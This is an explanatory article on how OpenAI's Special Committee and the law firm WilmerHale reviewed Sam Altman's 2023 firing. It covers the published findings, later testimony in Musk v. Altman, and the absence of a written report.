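# OpenAI's Special Committee and the WilmerHale review of Sam Altman's firing

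## How did the Special Committee come about, and what did it ask WilmerHale to examine?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later the directors agreed to take him back, and most of them gave up their seats. The terms included an outside inquiry into what had happened. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a Special Committee of the board to oversee the inquiry and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI posted a summary of the findings that was a few paragraphs long. WilmerHale had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors who fired him. It concluded that those directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI has never published the evidence or reasoning behind those conclusions.

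### A board with no shareholders above it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise the money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit, with anything beyond it going to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The charter states OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

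Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, that the directors could "essentially take decisions unilaterally". Investors did have informal influence, because they supplied the money and Microsoft supplied the computers.

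The board had six members on November 17. Three were OpenAI co-founders: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI later called this group the "prior Board", though it often used the term for only the four members who acted against Altman.

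Three directors had left the board earlier in 2023, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. A majority was four, so removing Altman against his and Brockman's wishes required the votes of all four other directors. On November 16, a day before the announcement, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document ending Altman's employment, according to evidence in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Field (2026) reported this from the trial in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

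### November 16 to 21, 2023

Sutskever had put the case against Altman in writing, and he described how in sworn testimony for the Musk lawsuit in October 2025 (available online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). After he talked with the three outside directors about Altman, one or all of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo, with most or all of the screenshots coming from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He used a form of disappearing email to send it only to the three outside directors, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman and sent that to the board too.

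Sutskever later said the process "was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Platformer reported that the directors also had a tactical reason to hurry. Once they knew they had a majority, they wanted to act before Altman found out, because they expected him to fight back as hard as he could. They planned much less carefully for the days after the firing.

OpenAI (2023) explained the firing publicly in roughly one sentence, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. The directors gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the same day. They later indicated that there had been no "malfeasance", but they never gave a detailed account of their reasons, as Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) noted.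 The explanation gave employees and investors who already trusted Altman very little reason to change their minds.

Talks about Altman's return began on Saturday, November 18, and went badly at first. By Monday morning the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing, which left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the only directors who still supported it.

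On that same Monday, Shear made the first public promise of an inquiry. The Hill reported that his plan for his first 30 days included hiring an independent investigator to look at the whole process up to that point and "generate a full report". He already thought the process and communications around the removal had been handled "very badly", according to a post quoted in The Star's *OpenAI's interim CEO pledges probe into Altman's exit, reform management* (2023). Shear was out of the job within days, and although the inquiry went ahead, nobody was bound by his promise of a full report.

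### The terms of Altman's return

Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of three, with Taylor as chairman and Summers and D'Angelo as members. Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and had chaired Twitter's board before Musk bought it. Summers was a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat on the new board.

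The directors who had fired Altman mostly lost, but they won some concessions. They did not want the company to collapse or the staff to leave for Microsoft, a person familiar with the talks said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023). They also did not want to put Altman and Brockman back on the board, or to hand it over to new members who might not stand up to the two men. Altman's side had opened by asking for his reinstatement and the resignation of every director. According to Platformer, the directors held out and thereby kept D'Angelo on the board, won a say in choosing the new members, and secured an independent investigation. The board had already talked to Taylor about a seat before the firing.

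The investigation's intended scope is less clear, because the terms of the deal are known only through people who described them to reporters. At the time of the agreement, Axios described a plan to investigate the events that led up to the firing. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) reported that the outgoing directors had secured an investigation of Altman's conduct as well as of those events. Investigating his conduct would require examining whether the directors' complaints about him were true. An investigation of the events alone could be limited to how the four directors dismissed him, which their haste and silence made easy to criticize.

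The departing directors had clear reasons to want the second kind. They had made a serious accusation in public, had never backed it up, and were about to lose any power to investigate it themselves. The new board also had a reason to want an investigation. It had inherited a chief executive whom its predecessors had called less than candid, and it needed some basis for keeping him other than the staff's threat to quit.

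### Two directors and their lawyers

Altman's return became formal on November 29, when OpenAI published messages from Altman and Taylor to the staff. Altman wrote that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee "an independent review of recent events", but Taylor promised that "an independent committee of the Board" would oversee it. On December 8, Taylor announced that this committee consisted of Summers and himself.

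So D'Angelo had dropped out. OpenAI gave no reason, but the obvious one is that he would be a witness and could hardly supervise the people questioning him. He had signed the termination document, and he was probably also the director who had asked Sutskever for the screenshots.

A board usually forms a special committee when some directors or managers have a personal stake in a question. It hands the matter to a smaller group of directors who have no such stake, and that group often hires its own lawyers. OpenAI's case was unusual mainly because its board was so small. It had three members, and the Special Committee consisted of Taylor and Summers, leaving out only D'Angelo. Neither Taylor nor Summers had taken part in the firing, though both had joined the board through the deal that reversed it.

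The two men interviewed "several leading law firms" and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, according to a statement by Taylor reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Both were senior partners in the New York office, and Sahni, a former federal prosecutor in Manhattan, was about to become the firm's managing partner. WilmerHale often handles crises and investigations, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) listed Meta, Purdue Pharma and the video-game maker Activision Blizzard among the firm's clients for such work. Three days before OpenAI announced the hiring, the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, both coached by WilmerHale, had given disastrous testimony to Congress about antisemitism on campus.

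In an internal investigation, an organization hires outside lawyers to find out what happened inside it. The lawyers collect emails and other records, interview people, and report to whoever hired them. A company can order its employees to cooperate, but former directors and other outsiders can refuse, because the lawyers have no subpoena power. At the same time, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that can compel testimony, was looking into whether OpenAI had misled its investors, GZERO Media reported in early 2024.

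WilmerHale's client was the Special Committee, acting for OpenAI's board. In such a case, the client sets the questions, receives the findings and decides how much to disclose. The employees who had nearly brought the company down over Altman's firing had no right to the results. As far as anyone has disclosed, neither did the departing directors who had bargained for the investigation.

The client also holds the attorney-client privilege, which lets it keep confidential communications with its lawyers from courts and opponents. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that this is a large part of why boards like to use law firms. A company can learn about its own problems without giving that information to people who might sue it. He added that publicizing the findings is generally not in a company's interest. Simon Gaugush, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor,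 said in the same article that WilmerHale's assignment felt "more like a showpiece", meant to restore the confidence of investors and employees. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, expected the work to help the new board make credible decisions, but he warned that secrecy would make it look as if OpenAI had something to hide. In December 2023, nobody outside knew whether WilmerHale would produce a written report.

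### The mandate and the method

OpenAI described the subject of the WilmerHale review in detail only after the review was over. According to the published summary, the Special Committee retained the firm on December 8, 2023 to review the events concerning the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's termination as chief executive. Taken alone, that description suggests a narrow inquiry into how a dismissal came about.

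But OpenAI also wrote that the firm looked into "management and governance issues" that people had already raised with the prior Board, along with further issues the lawyers identified themselves. This wording is broad enough to include Altman's conduct. It would seem to cover the two memos Sutskever had sent to directors, which complained about how Altman and Brockman behaved as managers. OpenAI did not list the issues, however, so outsiders cannot tell from the summary which complaints the lawyers pursued, or whether they tested each one or merely noted that the directors had heard it.

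OpenAI gave few details of how WilmerHale conducted the review. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and "evaluated various corporate actions", which OpenAI did not specify. It also conducted "dozens of interviews" with members of the prior Board, OpenAI executives, advisors to the prior Board, and other witnesses. Many employees cooperated, as did current and former directors. The Special Committee gave the firm what OpenAI called the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and the lawyers briefed the committee several times on their progress and conclusions. OpenAI announced that the review was complete exactly three months after the committee hired the firm.

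Those numbers show that the lawyers did a fair amount of work for a dispute among six directors and a handful of executives, but they give little indication of what the lawyers focused on. OpenAI did not name the witnesses or give an exact count, and "members of OpenAI's prior Board" could mean all six or only some of them. It also didn't describe the documents. It would help to know, for instance, whether they included text messages, because so much of the communication that November was by text. Field counted 78 messages between Altman and Murati in one 14-hour stretch from Sunday evening to Monday morning.

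OpenAI also withheld the terms of WilmerHale's engagement. These terms would normally set out the questions the client wants answered, any limits on the work, and the form of the lawyers' report. Without them, outsiders cannot check whether the Special Committee asked WilmerHale to decide if Altman had misled the board, or only to explain why the directors believed he had.

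## What did the published summary find, and does later testimony fit it?

The published summary, which OpenAI wrote, gives WilmerHale's conclusions in two paragraphs. Most of the conclusions concern what the directors who fired Altman believed, why they acted and how they went about it. WilmerHale's judgment of Altman's own conduct appears only in the last clause.

### What the lawyers concluded

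The summary's main finding is that a "breakdown in trust" between the prior Board and Altman led to the firing. The phrase assigns no blame, since trust can break down because a chief executive lies, because directors become suspicious without good reason, or both. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out on the day of its release that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust or how it escalated into a dismissal.

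WilmerHale also examined the directors' November 17 post, in which they said Altman had not been "consistently candid". The firm concluded that the post "accurately recounted" their decision and their reasons for it. This finding helped the departing directors because it meant that their complaint about candor was not a pretext. It did not establish whether the complaint was true.

WilmerHale ruled out the main explanations that people had speculated about since November. According to OpenAI, the decision to fire Altman did not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The directors thought removing Altman would ease "internal management challenges" and did not expect it to destabilize the company.

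WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. Even so, it found that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor told reporters that day that the review had concluded the old board "acted in good faith" and that its trust had broken down with both Altman and Brockman, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The published summary includes neither point. Its findings on trust mention only Altman, and it does not use the words "good faith".

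### Could fire, had to fire, should have fired

"Broad discretion" means that the board was allowed to dismiss Altman. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in him, without proving misconduct. "Did not mandate removal" means that nothing Altman had done forced the directors to dismiss him. Both conclusions are compatible with a lot of bad behavior. Even if a chief executive misled his directors several times, a law firm could still decide that they were free to respond with a warning or stricter reporting rules.

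OpenAI never stated what standard WilmerHale used for "mandate", and people have interpreted the finding in opposite ways. Altman's defenders can argue that outright lies to a board would surely require removal, so the lawyers must not have found any. Marcus's *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* argues that Altman's actions must have played at least some part in the breakdown, since OpenAI did not say the directors had imagined it. He may well be right, but both arguments draw a conclusion from something OpenAI left out.

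The summary contains no finding on whether firing Altman was wise. Gerut's article described the review as finding that the board "should not have fired Altman", which is stronger than WilmerHale's finding that the board was not obliged to fire him.

The praise for Altman came from OpenAI's directors rather than WilmerHale. After reviewing the findings, the Special Committee recommended that the full board endorse the November 21 decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and expressed "full confidence" in both men. The full board did the same, and Taylor said the directors had unanimously concluded that the two were "the right leaders for OpenAI". The directors were judging who should run the company in March 2024, a few months after nearly all of its employees had threatened to leave without Altman. A director could sensibly vote to keep him while believing that he had misled the previous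 board. But OpenAI published the findings, the recommendation and the vote of confidence in a single announcement, so a reader could easily mistake the vote for WilmerHale's verdict.

### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist on May 26, 2024, that several senior leaders had brought "grave concerns" to the board. These leaders believed that Altman had cultivated "a toxic culture of lying" and had behaved in ways that "can be characterized as psychological abuse", as BGR reported. The two former directors stood by the dismissal. They thought later events were a bad sign for OpenAI's ability to govern itself, citing Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff.

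Two days later Toner gave examples on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. Tong (2024), in *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*, called this her first detailed account. Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that two executives had sent directors screenshots and other documents to support their complaints about Altman. She also said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for directors to know whether those processes worked. She said that after she published a research paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

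Toner's paper came out in October 2023, and it criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a competitor. Sutskever was no ally of Altman by then, but he testified in his deposition that he found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. At one point he had expressed support for removing Toner or asking her to leave, and he had discussed the idea with Altman. So Altman did not invent the objection to her, but he is accused of misrepresenting another director's position on it. The Wall Street Journal reported that some directors compared notes and concluded that he had left one of them with a misleading impression that another wanted Toner removed. In March 2024 Altman apologized for a dispute with a former board member, most likely Toner, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care".

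Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist on May 30. They did not accept the two women's claims about events at OpenAI, and they regretted that Toner kept returning to issues that the review had "thoroughly examined". They also said that both women had given the review "ample input".

Taylor and Summers's main argument concerned safety. They wrote that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of ai safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement", and supported this by quoting the finding that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security". That finding is narrower than their claim in two respects. First, product safety or security is only one kind of AI safety concern. A director might worry, for example, that the board was getting false information about safety reviews without thinking that any particular product was dangerous. Second, the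 finding is about the directors' motives, while Taylor and Summers's claim was about whether the facts required a dismissal.

Taylor and Summers's sentence is defensible if it rests on the finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, since that would cover any conduct related to safety. But the same reasoning would apply to lying, and they did not mention that the review had found a loss of trust. Marcus centered his criticism on this. He wrote that the old board had accused Altman of a lack of candor and had never said it fired him over an immediate safety problem, so Taylor and Summers were rebutting a claim nobody had made.

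The rest of the reply did little to rebut Toner's examples. Taylor and Summers said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. When an anonymous critic of Toner raised a similar objection on X, Marcus replied that the earlier release was a tool for programmers and that directors needed to hear about the consumer product. In any case, the model's age has no bearing on whether anyone told the board. Taylor and Summers also said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). This is some evidence of how he treated the new directors but weak evidence of how he had treated their predecessors, especially since he had just lost his job over the issue and had good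 reason to be careful.

### Sutskever's memo and its sources

In March 2025 Keach Hagey published an account of the firing in The Wall Street Journal. That October, Sutskever testified under oath about the material the directors had relied on. WilmerHale had interviewed Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, so it almost certainly knew about Sutskever's memo on Altman when it reached its conclusions.

On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He testified that he thought termination was the appropriate response. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

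Questioning by Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, showed how much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati. Sutskever had written that the startup incubator Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior when he ran it. Murati had told him this, based on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. (Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has said that it did not fire Altman.) Murati was also the source of a claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, which Sutskever did not check with Brockman. He also had not spoken to the other employees whose experiences he described. "It didn't occur to me," he testified. He had fully believed what Murati told him.

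Sutskever had some direct knowledge. One section of his memo described Altman telling him and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run. But Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation". The memo included his suggestions of people for the directors to talk to. He did not know whether they had followed up, and did not remember discussing it with them.

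This supports WilmerHale's finding that the directors acted without a full inquiry. The deposition also supports the finding that they did not foresee the upheaval. Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's departure. Within three days, nearly all of them had signed the letter demanding that Altman return.

The deposition shows that the directors did too little to test a serious allegation before they acted. It does not show that the memo's accusations were false, and Murati was in a good position to know about many of them.

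### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission and enriching themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts. His lawyers used the 2023 firing to attack Altman's honesty, so the jury in Oakland heard from most of the people involved in it. On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed them, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury therefore did not decide whether the board had been justified in firing Altman. Musk said he would appeal.

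The former directors mostly repeated under oath what they had said in 2024. In a video deposition, Toner told the jury that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media and that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but her account matches the one Toner gave in 2024.

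McCauley described "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) listed as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that OpenAI's senior leaders had raised. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She had also heard that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty.

McCauley's list is broader than the statement of November 17, which mentioned only Altman's communications with the board. Much of Sutskever's memo was also about how Altman treated his executives. The statement may have been accurate, as WilmerHale found, but it left out a good part of what had alarmed the directors. WilmerHale's reference to "internal management challenges" is the only sign of those complaints in the findings OpenAI published.

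Murati's testimony is harder for either side to use. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", and that he created chaos, undermined her as technology chief, and at times deceived her and others. Yet Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and that in November 2023 she pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing. She feared that OpenAI was about to fall apart. Although she supplied most of the evidence against Altman, her position is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

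Murati and Sutskever had interests of their own, since both now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever confirmed the memo's central charge in front of the jury even though he stood to lose a great deal by damaging OpenAI. He testified that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

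Altman testified on May 12. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he said, and he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. He disputed how Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, characterized the other witnesses' accusations. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that he denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He said the firing had blindsided him and called it an "incredible betrayal". According to Quartz (2026), he said the board had given him little justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming. That fits WilmerHale's finding that he had no chance to answer the directors' concerns.

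He also agreed that there had "clearly" been a breakdown of trust. So by 2026 everyone accepted the review's main finding, but they still disagreed about whether Altman had caused the breakdown by lying. If WilmerHale reached a view on that, OpenAI did not publish it.

### The disputed safety approvals

The finding about product safety is the hardest to reconcile with later evidence. Several complaints against Altman concerned what he had told people about safety reviews.

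One group of complaints dates from the release of GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. These complaints concern candor toward the board and are specific enough that an investigator with the committee's records could have checked them.

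Another dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman incorrectly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. She then checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Sutskever had included the episode in a section of his memo whose title accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion.

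Murati took part in the conversations with Altman and Kwon, so her testimony is stronger evidence than Sutskever's memo, which relied on her. It is still one person's account of a disagreement among three people. Molo went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but Molo had asked him to assume the facts were true. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there.

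None of this testimony shows that the directors fired Altman because they thought a product was dangerous, so WilmerHale's finding fits the testimony if read narrowly. But the finding is wrong if it means that safety had nothing to do with the firing, because the directors lost trust in Altman partly over his statements about safety reviews. They were responsible for making sure that OpenAI developed its technology for the public's benefit, and they could not do that if they could not believe what he told them about those reviews.

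## Why was no report published, and how independent was the review?

OpenAI could settle some of these disputes by publishing WilmerHale's evidence and reasoning. For two years, people outside the company tended to assume that OpenAI had a full report and was keeping it confidential. As late as February 2026, PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026) referred to a report that OpenAI had not made public.

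### Briefings instead of a report

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale had produced no written report. They had worked on their profile of Altman for about a year and a half and interviewed more than 100 people. Soon afterwards, in The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said they had confirmed that the lawyers gave their findings only in oral briefings, and that the public received only a press release of about 800 words.

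Tech Brew repeated the claim, but it was summarizing the New Yorker article, so the evidence comes from one investigation. The claim is probably right, because people involved in the review have reportedly argued that it did not need a written report, and they would be unlikely to argue that if they had one.

WilmerHale almost certainly wrote down a good deal during the review. In March 2024 OpenAI described the board's confidence in Altman and Brockman as "based on the record developed by WilmerHale", and lawyers who interview dozens of people normally keep notes. But there seems to be no document that connects the evidence to the conclusions. Without one, even a director with access to every file would have to redo much of the work to see why the lawyers reached those conclusions.

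It is also unclear who received the briefings. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had, and Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board later had. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Farrow this was a lie. Farrow thought Altman's answer was untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. He also said that some unnamed board members were already complaining that they should have been briefed. If they were not, some directors who now supervise Altman may know little more about the findings than the public does.

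Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, testified in Musk v. Altman that he never received a specific explanation for the firing beyond the public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid", according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*.

### Privilege, and how a company can lose it

Attorney-client privilege protects OpenAI's confidential exchanges with WilmerHale, but not the underlying facts. Opposing lawyers can still ask an executive under oath whether he misled the board, even if he has already discussed it with the company's lawyers.

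A written report is riskier than an oral briefing, even though privilege in principle protects both equally. Someone can leak the report, and an opponent who obtains it can quote it line by line. A judge might also decide that privilege never applied, because the company commissioned the work mainly for business or public relations reasons rather than for legal advice. OpenAI had some reason to worry about that argument, since restoring the confidence of staff and investors was an obvious purpose of the review. It also had opponents who would have wanted the document. The Securities and Exchange Commission was already making inquiries, and Musk had filed his first lawsuit, in a California state court, about a week before the review ended.

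Publishing only part of the findings creates a different problem, because a client who reveals a privileged communication to outsiders generally gives up, or "waives", the protection for it. The waiver can extend to material the client never released. If a company relies in court on the favorable part of its lawyers' work, the judge may order it to produce the rest on the same subject, because it would be unfair for the company to quote the conclusions while hiding the evidence against them. Courts are less strict about statements made outside a lawsuit, but a cautious lawyer would still advise a client to publish only the conclusions and leave out what witnesses told the investigators.

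That is roughly what OpenAI published. The legal risks therefore explain fairly well why the summary was so short. Those risks would have been much the same whether the unpublished evidence helped Altman or hurt him, so the secrecy is not a sign of guilt.

The risks do less to explain why nobody wrote a report at all, since a company can commission a privileged report, give it to its directors and never release it. Some companies do publish. Bloomberg Law mentioned the law firm Covington & Burling, which published a civil rights audit of Starbucks after the company was accused of racial bias. Farrow said many of the legal experts he consulted found WilmerHale's decision not to put its findings in writing extraordinary, and that it shocked many people at OpenAI. He did not name them in the interview.

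The absence of a report could matter again if OpenAI goes public. Farrow pointed out that shareholders could then use Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law to demand the documents behind the review. Section 220 lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct, but only if those records exist.

### What Enron published

Farrow contrasted the OpenAI review with the inquiries into Enron and WorldCom, which collapsed in accounting scandals in 2001 and 2002. Both inquiries led to published reports hundreds of pages long. Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, which later became part of WilmerHale, was the law firm on both.

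The Enron document is usually called the Powers report, after William Powers, the law school dean who chaired the committee that wrote it. It came out in February 2002 and ran to about 200 pages. The setup was similar to OpenAI's. Powers had joined Enron's board during the crisis to lead the inquiry, and his small committee of directors worked with outside lawyers.

The Enron committee named the executives involved and explained, deal by deal, how partnerships run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had traded with the company and helped it hide losses. It calculated that Fastow had made at least $30 million from them. It also described the limits of its work, including that it could not compel outsiders to cooperate and did not have full access to the records of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Readers could check its conclusions by comparing the transactions it described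 with Enron's public filings. Members of Congress questioned Powers about the findings within days.

Because no report was published, nobody outside OpenAI can check WilmerHale's findings against the evidence. On the complaint that Altman misstated the GPT-4 safety approvals, for example, a written report could have quoted the safety committee's decision, set out what Altman told the directors, and given his explanation. Readers could then have judged whether he had lied, made a mistake, or been misunderstood.

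The comparison with Enron is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Enron had filed for bankruptcy two months before the Powers report came out and was under federal investigation, so it had much less to lose by publishing. Its misconduct was also recorded in contracts and accounting entries, while much of the dispute about Altman concerns what he said in conversation. A report could still have set out the conflicting accounts side by side, as courts routinely do.

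Because OpenAI published only a short summary, without the evidence, people read a lot into it. On the day it was released, Gerut wrote that it ended speculation that Altman had done something "nefarious". The Information called the outcome his "complete exoneration", which WilmerHale's published findings do not support. It then mocked the lawyers for concluding what anyone who had followed the news in November already knew.

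### Who chose the overseers

OpenAI called the review independent. Because WilmerHale took its questions from the Special Committee, the review's independence from management depended mostly on Taylor and Summers.

Critics object that Altman was involved in choosing both men. Farrow described them as two board members whom Altman "helped install", and a trial exhibit partly supports him. In the exhibit, a text thread from November 21, 2023, Altman asked Nadella and two other Microsoft executives for their views on possible directors. GeekWire reported that by that evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself back as chief executive but without a board seat.

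Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was smart but "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept it, given his conversations with Summers and the situation. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

Altman seems to have settled for a compromise he disliked rather than picked a friendly judge. The departing directors had to agree to the new board too, and they had been talking to Taylor about a seat before they fired Altman. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. So both sides could reject a candidate, as two parties to a dispute might when choosing an arbitrator.

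The thread shows that Altman had talked privately with Summers before Summers joined the board that would investigate him. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The two sides were also no longer equal after the deal, because the departing directors lost their seats while Altman went on working with the people overseeing the inquiry. Taylor and Summers later cited six months of almost daily contact with Altman in his defense, and three of those months fell during the review.

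I would be easy to overstate this.

No evidence has emerged that either man steered the outcome, and their dealings with Altman don't imply it, because new directors can hardly avoid dealing with their chief executive. But a finding that Altman had to go would have put them in the same position as their predecessors in November, with the staff threatening to leave.

### Scope, confidentiality and clear wrongdoing

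Other criticisms, most of them anonymous, concern how the lawyers worked. As the review was ending in March 2024, critics citing unnamed sources claimed that it covered little beyond the firing. OpenAI described a broader review that included management and governance issues, and Taylor and Summers later said that Toner and McCauley had given the review "ample input".

Neither reply fully answers the criticism. A witness can talk for hours about a subject the lawyers have no instructions to pursue. OpenAI also published no finding on some obvious subjects, such as whether Altman's outside investments conflicted with his job, though WilmerHale may have examined those subjects.

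The same critics claimed that the investigators did not offer witnesses confidentiality. If so, that was fairly normal, because lawyers conducting an internal investigation usually warn witnesses at the start of an interview that they represent the company, and that the company alone decides whether to disclose what the witnesses tell them. WilmerHale could not have promised witnesses that it would withhold their statements from its client.

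Still, the usual practice may have worked badly here. An employee with a complaint about Altman would have taken it to lawyers working for a board that had just reinstated him. Even Sutskever, a director and co-founder, had hidden his memo from Altman. More junior employees had stronger reasons to keep quiet, though nobody has shown how many did.

A more serious complaint, again reportedly from unnamed people, is that the inquiry looked more for clear wrongdoing than for a lack of candor. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that he and Farrow had found no "smoking gun" in the material behind the firing, but many smaller incidents that together persuaded people like Sutskever that they could not trust Altman. An investigator looking for fraud or theft could review all of those incidents and find nothing that required a dismissal.

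WilmerHale considered candor to some extent, since it found that trust had broken down and that the directors had given their real reasons. People involved in the review reject the criticism more broadly and call the inquiry independent. But a written report would have been most useful for a pattern of small incidents, which is harder to convey in a short briefing than a single offense such as embezzlement. To judge whether twenty minor misstatements amount to dishonesty, a director needs to see the dates, messages and explanations together.

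### The review in court

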